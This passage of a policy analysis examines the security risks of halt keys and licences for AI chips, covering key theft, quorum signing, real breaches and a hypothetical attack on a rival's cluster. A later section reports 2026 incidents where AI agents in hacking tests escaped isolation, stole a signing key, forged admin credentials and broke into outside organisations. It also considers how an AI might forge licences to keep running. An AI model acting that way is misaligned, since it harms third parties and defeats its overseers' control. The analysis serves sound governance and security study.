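| What the attacker does | Unauthorised halt | Blocked halt | Forged permission to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a halt-command key | Yes, on every chip the command reaches | Only if the key also signs orders to resume | Only if the key also signs orders to resume |
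| Steals a licence key | No, with one exception | Yes | Yes |
| Destroys the licensing service and its keys | Yes, as allowances run out | No | No |
| Captures the licensing service | Yes, by withholding licences | Yes | Yes |
| Steals the firmware-signing key | Yes, if the thief can install firmware | Yes, if the licence check is in firmware | Not needed once the check is gone |

A thief who copies a licence key can let chips run but cannot stop them, because the regulator still has the key and can sign licences for everyone else. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to prevent the regulator from signing or delivering licences. Destroying the key would mean destroying every backup, which is probably much harder than copying the key. Even then, the chips would keep running until their allowances were used up, so their owners would have some warning.

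The exception comes from the 2024 design's rule that each licence must have a higher serial number than any the chip has used. If a thief forged a licence with the highest possible serial number and got it onto someone else's chip, no later licence from the regulator could have a higher number, so the chip would stop for good when its allowance ran out. A limit on how far the number may jump would prevent this, but Petrie's list of checks does not include one. His 2025 design avoids this problem if it uses random numbers, which have no order. Forzani's message counter might need the same limit.

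The regulator's response to a theft could also cause a halt, because replacing the key could stop any chip that misses the change. If the key is built into the circuit, the regulator can only tolerate the forged licences or stop using the key, which would halt every chip that depends on it.

Moving the licence check into hardware would stop a thief with a firmware-signing key from blocking a halt, but the thief could still cause one. Petrie's 2025 design puts the check in security blocks that treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, so altered firmware could not switch them off. An ordinary processor on the chip may, however, carry the blocks' requests out and the licences back in. If the thief's firmware discarded the licences, the blocks would shut the chip down.

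### Spare licences

The 2024 design lets owners keep spare licences in case the licensing service fails. If each licence lasts eight days and a chip has two spares, the chip runs for another 16 to 24 days after a failure, depending on how much of its current licence is left. A halt ordered by the regulator would take just as long. The chip receives no new licences whether the regulator has lost its key or is refusing to sign, so the spares delay a rightful halt by as much as they delay an unauthorised one.

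Petrie regards stockpiled licences mainly as a way for owners to evade a halt. He suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. His 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, and emergency channels such as satellite links or physically transported storage devices.

Restarts are a weak point in both designs, because a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when the power goes off. In the 2024 design, the chip can then use a stored licence. In the 2025 design, a block that uses random numbers cannot store licences, because the authority cannot sign a number that the block has not yet generated. If the power failed while the licensing service was down, chips with such blocks would not work until the service returned.

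Petrie's paper includes a variant that would solve this, though he proposed it because random number generators are hard to verify. Each block would combine a permanent identity with a counter, so the authority could predict the block's next requests and sign licences for them in advance. A block would need about 2,000 one-way fuse bits for five years of daily licences.

### Separate keys for each batch of chips

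Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit how many chips any one theft could affect. Suppose each key independently has a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year. With a single key, the authority has a 1 percent chance each year of losing control of every chip. With 100 equal batches, each with its own key, the chance that a thief gets at least one key rises to about 63 percent, but each theft affects only 1 percent of the chips. The average share of chips affected is the same, but separate keys protect the authority against losing control of every chip at once.

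This protection is more useful for halt commands than for licences. A thief with one batch's halt-command key can stop only that batch, but a smuggler with one batch's licence key can look for chips from that batch to buy.

The keys must also be independent in practice. If all 100 were in the same hardware security module, an intruder on the computer that sends it requests could use every one of them. The 2025 design builds its public key into the masks, the templates that print the chip's circuits, so each new key needs at least one new mask. That probably makes small batches of chips expensive.

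### How much a quorum helps

With a quorum signature, an attacker has to compromise several key holders. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. If a signature needs two of three holders, the chance that the attacker compromises exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125 percent, because there are three possible pairs. The chance of compromising all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent, so the total is about 0.73 percent. The same method gives about 0.12 percent if a signature needs three of five holders.

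But the holders may share a weakness, such as the same software, supplier or source of information. If there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that defeats all of them at once, the total chance of compromise for three of five is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1 percent.

| Arrangement | Independent holders | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5.95% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 1.7% |
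| Three of five | 0.12% | 1.1% |

Requiring three of five key holders instead of one cuts the risk by a factor of about 43 if the holders are independent, but only by a factor of about 5 if they share the flaw. With the shared flaw, adding more holders cannot bring the risk below 1 percent. Nobody has measured the real probabilities for a halt authority, so these figures only illustrate how the risks combine.

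A quorum for licences also gives its members the power to stop chips. Petrie's example of a threshold is two thirds of the approved regulators, which would be four out of six. An attacker would have to compromise four regulators to forge licences, but would only have to put three out of action to halt the chips, since the remaining three could not sign. If each regulator independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, and the same chance of being put out of action, the chance of forgery is about 0.009 percent and the chance of a halt is about 0.22 percent, roughly 25 times as high. Three regulators could also halt the chips by refusing to sign. If chips instead halt on a signed command, a high threshold makes an unauthorised halt harder but a rightful one easier to obstruct.

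### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion to a shared flaw of this kind on 21 February 2025. Most of that money was in a "cold" wallet, used for long-term storage, which required at least three employees to approve every transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer when they were giving the attackers control of the wallet.

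The Bybit attackers got the signers to approve the theft without stealing their keys. The signers all used the same outside service, Safe{Wallet}, to prepare and review transactions, and the attackers had altered its website after compromising a developer's computer. The site worked normally for other customers. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on their own signing devices, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

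A more careful check might have caught the altered request, but the devices would have made that hard. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the genuine and altered requests and found that they looked similar and that much of the content was unreadable to a person. Bybit had also approved a transaction of the same unusual type a month earlier. The researchers think that a simpler wallet, limited to the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, could have shown the signers a readable request. They also suggest that an independent service checking each transaction against fixed rules might have prevented the theft.

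Both ideas would suit a halt authority. A signed message could have room only for a chip's identity, an allowance and an expiry date, leaving no space for a disguised instruction. The independent check matters more for licences, because at 23,000 signatures a second each holder's computer would have to decide which requests to approve. If all the holders took their list of authorised chips from one shared database, an intruder who altered it could get a full quorum of genuine signatures. Each holder would need its own copy of the list and its own software for checking it. Five government agencies that bought the same system from one contractor would provide protection closer to that of one holder than of five.

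### Copying a key and misusing the signer

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that puts a checking program between an AI system and the machinery it controls, such as a car. The program follows only rules that an authorised person has signed. The private key is in a chip inside a USB device. The chip creates the key itself and has no function for exporting it, so the paper concludes that key leakage is "technically completely blocked" as long as nobody physically attacks the hardware.

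This holds fairly well for copying, but it does not cover an attacker who calculates the private key from the public one, as Castellucci did with GivEnergy's. The paper assumes that the only way to break a sound cryptographic system is to try every possible key. Factoring an RSA key is far quicker than that, so RSA keys have to be much longer than they would if the assumption were true.

Misuse is a separate problem from leaks, because the USB chip signs any digest the computer sends it and cannot check what the digest represents. Wang and colleagues write that their chip keeps the key from being "leaked or misused", but blocking export of the key from the chip prevents only leaks. To prevent misuse, they rely on the signing computer, which runs only software with a valid signature, and stays offline and can be switched off between uses. These precautions would have made the Bybit attack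 harder, since the signers would not have depended on a website. They would not help if someone had altered the file before the signer brought it to the computer, or if the signer acted under threat.

Adobe experienced this kind of misuse in 2012. Intruders took over a server it used to build software and had it request signatures for malicious programs. The requests reached Adobe's signing service "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", according to a company statement quoted by The Next Web (2012). The server's only right in the signing system was to request signatures, which was enough to get the programs signed. Adobe confirmed that the private key had never left its hardware security module, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, but it still had to revoke the certificate.

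Such an intruder can sign only until the owner shuts them out, so the damage depends on what they sign before then. In a few minutes, they could sign orders to halt every chip that accepts the key. With the 2024 licence design, they could sign years of licences for later use, with rising serial numbers. With the 2025 design, they could sign licences only for random numbers that the blocks had already generated, so the forged licences would soon run out. Random numbers therefore protect against misuse of the signer better than serial numbers do, although they rule out spare licences.

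### Off-switches in electricity meters

Electricity companies faced a similar question before anyone proposed halt keys for AI chips. In 2010 Britain planned to replace 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart ones that suppliers could turn off remotely. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge University examined the plan in "Who controls the off switch?". According to The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010), they warned that attackers might now be able to cause blackouts through the meters, when previously they had to reach well-defended power stations and lines. The danger came from combining disconnection commands, remote software updates and the keys that authenticate both. A software error could have the same effect.

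The Register names two of their remedies, shared control and a local override. Shared control is the idea behind a quorum. A local override would let someone at the meter turn the power back on, which works for electricity because suppliers and most households both want it to stay on. But an AI chip's owner may be the person the halt is meant to stop, and an unlimited override would make the halt voluntary.

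A limited override might still be useful. A chip could let its owner cancel a halt once, for three days, and record this in a one-way fuse. That would give an innocent data centre time to contact the authority, but it would also let a smuggler keep computing for three days after a rightful halt.

Britain's smart meter network has since limited how many commands a company can send. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, energy companies set a limit on each kind of critical command. The network's operator, the Data Communications Company (DCC), carries messages between the companies and the meters, and holds back those that exceed the limit. If a company has not set a limit for a critical command, it is zero. The DCC also sets its own limits.

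Raising a limit takes up to 72 hours, or 24 if the company can justify the urgency. If the new limit doesn't follow the DCC's guidance, the DCC phones a senior person at the company to confirm it. The company has 120 hours to review held messages. Once it sends a signed request to release them, the DCC has up to 24 hours to act.

A thief with one energy company's signing key could therefore send only as many commands as that company normally does, unless the thief also raised the limit. But the limits can also delay genuine commands. Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017) explains that once a company exceeds its limit, the DCC also holds later commands of the same kind. If a halt authority used the same rule, forged orders could use up the limit and delay a genuine one. The report also found that companies might overlook the DCC's email warnings, and proposed automatic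 alerts at a cost of about £980,000.

Such limits work only if every command has to pass through the network that enforces them. An AI chip would carry out any correctly signed halt command, whatever route it took, so a thief could bypass the network. To prevent this, the chip could require a second signature from the network's operator, much as Macs require Apple's approval as well as the developer's signature.

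### Whether delays would defeat an emergency stop

Limits like those for British meters could delay a mass halt by a day or more. The delay would hardly matter for smuggled chips, and it might be tolerable if a regulator wanted to stop a training run that had weeks left. But the halt would be far too slow to stop an AI system that was attacking other computers or copying itself to them.

A delay inside the chip would have similar drawbacks but would not depend on a network. For example, each chip that received a valid order could have a 10 percent chance of stopping in each following hour. On average, half of a cluster would stop within about seven hours and 90 percent within about 22. An owner who saw chips stopping in the first hour could ask the authority to cancel the order. The delay would protect the owner's remaining chips better than the work in progress, because losing a tenth of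 the chips can interrupt a training run that uses all of them, though in a real emergency that interruption would be useful.

Cancelling a halt order would need a separate key, held by different people. If the halt key could also cancel orders, a thief who stole it could reverse the authority's legitimate halts. A thief who stole only the cancelling key could block halts but not cause them.

Another option is to slow the chips at once and stop them later. Ma and Forzani criticise full shutdown as "a single point of failure" that also disables harmless work. They propose circuits that restrict parts of a GPU's memory system. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one of these resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent, which would make the same work take up to about five times as long. They leave open who should be allowed to trigger the slowdown.

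An authority could allow a single key holder to slow chips by up to 80 percent for 24 hours, and require a quorum and a delay for a complete stop. Someone who stole one key could then do only limited damage, although slowing a rival's chips for a day would still be expensive for the rival. The slowdown would also leave a dangerous AI system running at a fifth of its normal speed or more.

In an emergency the authority can also telephone the data centre, whose staff can turn off their machines without a halt key. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly relies on orders to companies. An instant halt command would add most where the owner refuses to cooperate or cannot be found, but such an owner could disconnect the chips from any network that might deliver it. Withholding a licence would stop those chips without a command, but only after days. The case for accepting the risk of an instant halt key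 therefore rests on a fairly narrow set of emergencies, in which the owner will not act but the chips can still receive the command.

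## How a stolen halt key could be used against a rival's compute

Suppose that in a few years every data-centre chip from one large vendor obeys halt commands signed with a single key. A government wants to slow down a foreign AI company that is training a model on 100,000 of these chips. The scenario uses a halt command because a stolen licence key would mostly help a thief keep chips running. No such attack is known, but most of its stages resemble past events.

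### Getting a signature to the chips

The first stage, obtaining a valid signature, has the strongest precedents. Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key, and the Adobe and Bybit attackers got valid signatures without copying a key. These cases show that an attacker can obtain a valid signature, but they give little indication of how likely that is here, because a key for emergency orders would be used far less often than Microsoft's or Adobe's.

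It is much harder to judge how easily a thief could get the order to the chips. Viasat's attacker used the network that managed the modems, and many of the French refrigeration controllers were open to the internet. A well-run AI cluster should be better protected than either. But the authority would want a channel that uncooperative owners cannot easily close, and making it more dependable for the authority would also make it more dependable for a thief. The whole scenario depends on how open this channel would be, which is conjecture because nobody has built one.

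### Choosing targets and stopping them

The attacker in this scenario wants to stop one company's chips and leave the rest alone. Storm-0558 could be selective because each forged token named one user. A halt command that named individual chips would allow similar precision, but the attacker would need to know which chips the company owns. The vendor or a location-tracking service might have a list, which the attacker would also have to steal.

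A halt command sent to every chip that accepted the key would also affect users other than the rival, perhaps including companies in the attacker's own country. NVIDIA lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and city traffic management among the uses of its GPUs. Halt proposals concern data-centre chips, not the ones inside a scanner, but many services run on rented data-centre chips. The attack on Viasat, which cut the remote link to German wind turbines, suggests that some attackers accept such side effects.

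The stop would be quick, as it was at Viasat and Stryker. The company would lose the training done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Developers save checkpoints regularly, so most of the loss would be the time taken to restart.

### Detection and attribution

Staff would notice 100,000 stopped chips within minutes but might take much longer to recognise a forged order. Microsoft, for example, spent ten days on a wrong theory about its stolen key. If each chip recorded the last order it carried out, the owner could find the cause sooner by asking the authority whether it had sent that order. The authority would have no record of the order if the attacker had copied the key. If the attacker had instead tricked the authority's system into signing the order, it would look proper in the authority's records, and the authority might at first defend it.

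If someone used a stolen key to halt a rival's chips, the first suspect would be the key's rightful holder. If an American agency held the key and a cluster in the Gulf stopped, the cluster's owners would reasonably suspect the US government. A denial would not settle the matter, because a government could halt a rival's chips and then blame a thief. Earlier cases offer little guidance, because nobody thought that Microsoft had erased Stryker's laptops.

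A recent intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, gives some idea of how long attribution takes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system but did not identify the system's owner. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own models were responsible and said so publicly the next day. Attribution was fast partly because OpenAI searched its own records and came forward, which a hostile government would not do. Whether leaders would wait for good evidence in a crisis is unknown.

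### What recovery would cost

The cost of a halt depends mainly on how long the chips stay idle and what an hour of use is worth. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 cloud providers post. In November 2026 the median was $5.45 an hour for GPUs released since 2024 and $1.60 for those from 2020 to 2023, such as the H100. At those prices, renting 100,000 accelerators for a day would cost about $13.1 million for the newer group or $3.8 million for the older one. The higher figure is less certain, because the newer group includes a consumer graphics card and large customers often negotiate discounts.

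If each of the cluster's 12,500 servers needs 20 minutes of hands-on repair, the work takes about 4,170 technician-hours. With 100 technicians working around the clock, which requires about 300 people in three shifts, the repair would take about 42 hours. With 100 technicians working one eight-hour shift a day, it would take more than five days.

The table adds 24 hours for finding the cause before repairs begin and assumes that the training run cannot resume until every server is back.

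| What recovery requires | Time idle (assumed) | Loss with 2020–2023 chips | Loss with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed order to resume | 12 hours | $1.9 million | $6.5 million |
| Hands-on repair of every server | 66 hours | $10.5 million | $36 million |
| New chips | 90 days | $346 million | $1.2 billion |

The last row leaves out the price of the new chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would add $3 billion.

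Owners would face that bill only if the chips' public key were fixed in the silicon, as the fingerprint of MSI's root key is, so that the attacker could stop the chips again after a repair. Even then, most owners would probably choose the far cheaper option of cutting the chips off from every channel that could carry a halt order. That would also block rightful orders, so an attack could leave the authority unable to halt the chips.

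Rental prices are an imperfect measure of loss, because an AI service may earn more from a chip than its rent, while an owner with spare capacity elsewhere could lose less by moving some of the work. Spare capacity may be hard to find, though. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described "a run on GPUs" and a 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices. An attack on ten such clusters at once would cause ten times the losses, and the owners would be competing for the same technicians and parts.

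A government could delay a competitor only modestly with a single halt. A 66-hour halt would add about 3 percent to a 90-day training run, and a month's delay would take 11 such attacks. A stolen key would therefore be most valuable if the chips' owner could not prevent repeat attacks, or if a few days mattered a lot, for example at the start of a war.

### Who might do it

| Actor | Likely aim | Closest precedent | Main restraint |
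|---|---|---|---|
| State | Delay a competitor, or disrupt an enemy in a crisis | Viasat; sabotage of nuclear programmes | Retaliation, and loss of the key after one use |
| Extortion group | Ransom | Lapsus$ and Money Message | A demonstration prompts the vendor to replace the key |
| Insider | Revenge, money or conviction | The Texas dealership | Needs accomplices if a quorum must sign |
| AI system | Keep itself running | None close; partial precedents in 2026 | Depends on what it can reach |

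States have sabotaged technology they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These operations match the motive in this scenario more closely than Viasat or Stryker, because they were meant to hold back a rival's technology. But all three targeted nuclear weapons or work the attackers feared would lead to them. A government would have to see a foreign company's training run as a comparable threat before it took the same risks.

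An extortion group would find the sums attractive. Money Message demanded $4 million from MSI, which is about seven hours' rent for a cluster of the newest chips. An extortion group could prove that it had the key with a small demonstration, but that would lead the vendor to replace the key, so extortion would work best with a key that nobody can replace. Paying would not make the victim safe, since the group could not prove that it had destroyed its copies of the key.

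An insider with authority to sign would not need to steal a key. The Texas case is good evidence that one person with a grudge will misuse a remote off-switch, though it involved a small business and a borrowed login. A quorum helps more against an insider than against most outsiders, because the insider has to recruit colleagues, any of whom might report the plan.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

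An AI system acting against its developers' wishes would usually gain more from blocking a halt than from causing one. It could keep running by forging licences or taking over the service that issues them. It might also halt the chips that run a competing system, but no recorded incident resembles that.

The most relevant case comes from the Hugging Face intrusion, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another on an internal software server, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test. On 13 July they also obtained the internal server's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. Six days later, agents gained administrator access to one of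 OpenAI's research clusters, and an alert that day led the company to investigate.

AI agents have already stolen a signing key and used it to extend their access, as the hacking group Storm-0558 did at Microsoft. An OpenAI team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, before the alert, but the people who led the response to an earlier outage in July did not realise its significance.

Other developers and governments found incidents too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by then had noticed the intrusions. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's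 tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*).

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic do not show AI systems rebelling against their developers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue, saying, "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." In Anthropic's cases, the prompt told the models they had no internet access, so for much of the time they treated real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal.

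The two companies' accounts of these incidents also describe no attempt to disable chips or resist a shutdown. The outage that the OpenAI agents caused on the internal software server on 4 July was a side effect of heavy use. Both companies had removed some of their usual safeguards for the tests, and OpenAI later found that its production setup could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. A key on a server that the agents were already using is also far easier to steal than a halt key in an offline module.

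But an agent can endanger a halt scheme without a hostile aim. OpenAI's agents took the signing key because it was useful for something else, and some kept collecting access and credentials for the group after drifting from their own tasks. Others refused to join in, which is encouraging, but a theft needs only a few willing agents. An agent that kept losing its chips to an expiring licence might treat the licence as one more obstacle.

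Members of Congress responded to the breach within days by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* (Sweezy, 2026). The developer would hold the shutdown controls that the bill requires, probably on or near the network where the AI system runs. A halt key held by an outside authority would be harder for such a system to reach. The July incident therefore supports both the case for an outside off-switch and the worry that its key could be stolen.

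OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. For now, its staff are supposed to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone able to trigger convincing false alarms could interrupt a company's work without a signing key.

### Whether a halt key adds risk

NVIDIA argues that kill switches create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Supporters of hardware controls can reply that AI chips already have a single point of failure, because a thief with the vendor's firmware-signing key could stop a chip and also do subtler things that a halt command cannot.

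This reply is right about the firmware key's power but leaves out the difficulty of getting forged firmware onto a rival's chips. Data-centre owners can test or delay a firmware update, whereas a halt command works without their consent. Suppose that a thief has a 0.5 percent chance each year of stealing each key, the rate implied by five thefts a year among 1,000 keys, and that a thief could get forged firmware onto a particular company's cluster one time in ten but a forged halt command eight times in ten. The yearly risk to that cluster would be 0.05 percent if only the firmware key existed and 0.45 percent, nine times as high, if a halt key existed too.

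Supporters can also reply that several organisations could share the authority to halt. In the earlier example, requiring three of five signatures cut the risk to about a fifth when the holders shared a weakness. The same reduction here would lower the halt key's risk from 0.4 to 0.08 percent and the total to 0.13 percent, still more than twice the risk without a halt key. All these inputs are invented, but the comparison depends mainly on how much easier it is to deliver a halt command than to install firmware, and little on the theft rate.

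Multiparty control of training runs, in which several parties must sign before a run begins, is also speculative, according to Ansari. No prototype exists, and designers have yet to settle how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. A state might not need a key, because it could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture that affects an entire production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, and it exists with or without a halt key.

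NVIDIA supports its case with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to the chips' keys through an escrow system, and researchers found flaws that could allow tampering. The comparison is fair for designs such as Forzani's, in which the authority would need a copy of every chip's secret, but weaker for designs in which the chip stores only a public key. NVIDIA says the Clipper Chip also damaged users' trust, and a halt key could do that under any design.

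NVIDIA rejects comparisons between a kill switch and the remote-wipe feature on phones, because remote wipe is optional and controlled by the user. But the attack on Stryker apparently used a similar feature, and the owner's control limited the damage to one company without preventing it. NVIDIA also likens a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A dealership in Austin had a similar system, and a former employee misused it.

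Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question because it could lose foreign customers over a kill switch, but it is right that one halt-command key for all of a vendor's chips would add considerable risk. The argument is weaker against usage licences, where the added danger is that the licensing service could fail or be captured, rather than a copied key.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not halt keys exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

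*Superintelligence Strategy* considers a state that is close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals, so the rivals have reason to stop the project either way. They could use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run quietly, then attack the data centre's cooling or power openly, and finally fire missiles at it. Burying a large data centre would take years longer, cost far more, and still leave it open to hackers and insiders. The paper argues that a state that expects all this has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so it holds back.

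Critics question whether such a standoff would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that each side would need to be able to see what the other was doing and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impractical. That would leave only the threat of missiles, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, though he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also enforce the restraint on others.

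A shared halt key seems appealing because it would stop a project without killing anyone, its effect could be reversible, and it might still work after other kinds of sabotage had become too difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches" that could make the standoff more stable, but do not describe a design.

The risk of an unauthorised halt depends heavily on who has to sign the order. Suppose two rival states hold the keys and a thief has a 5 percent chance of compromising each, independently. If either state can order a halt alone, the thief needs only one key, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. If both must sign, the chance of a halt by the thief falls to 0.25 percent, but neither state can stop the other's project without the other's consent, so the switch no longer works as a deterrent. The states could still use it to enforce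 a pause they had both agreed on.

A stolen key is worse for stability than either arrangement. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but a thief who revealed the theft would prompt the authority to replace the key. The thief therefore has to keep the theft secret, which makes the key useful mainly for surprise. The thief would also have a reason to use it early, because the authority might replace it at any time.

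The owner's government might also misread a forged halt. If an extortion group stopped an American cluster, the US government might mistake it for Chinese sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes one kind of attack for another. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but a command that stopped all of a vendor's chips would stop both.

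### Whether states would refuse the chips

Ansari expects many states to find remote disablement unacceptable because it gives whoever controls it a single point of geopolitical leverage. He contrasts it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a nuclear facility remotely. This objection doesn't depend on theft, since even a perfectly secure American halt key would hardly reassure China. Fear of theft would matter more to allies and neutral customers, who might trust the authority's intentions but doubt its security.

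The mere suspicion that someone had stolen a halt key could have large effects. Barnett argues that states might stop relying on systems for monitoring chips under an international agreement if they thought subversion was likely enough. As a last resort, states might power off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the chips' ordinary economic use. A halt scheme would face the same problem, because no authority can prove that nobody has copied its key.

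States that refused the chips would struggle to replace them for now. Ansari points out that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the most advanced chip manufacturing, with Samsung and Intel as the only other producers. But he cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development. A compulsory halt key could have a similar effect, though this is an inference from the model, not one of its results. Even partial refusal would weaken the scheme, because the states most likely to refuse are among those a halt authority would most want to reach.

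Barnett recommends that governments consider requiring new AI chips to work only if they can securely prove their location. A chip that stops when this proof fails has a halt function, whatever its purpose, and an attacker who could interfere with the proof might be able to stop the chip. Buyers might object to location tracking for this reason.
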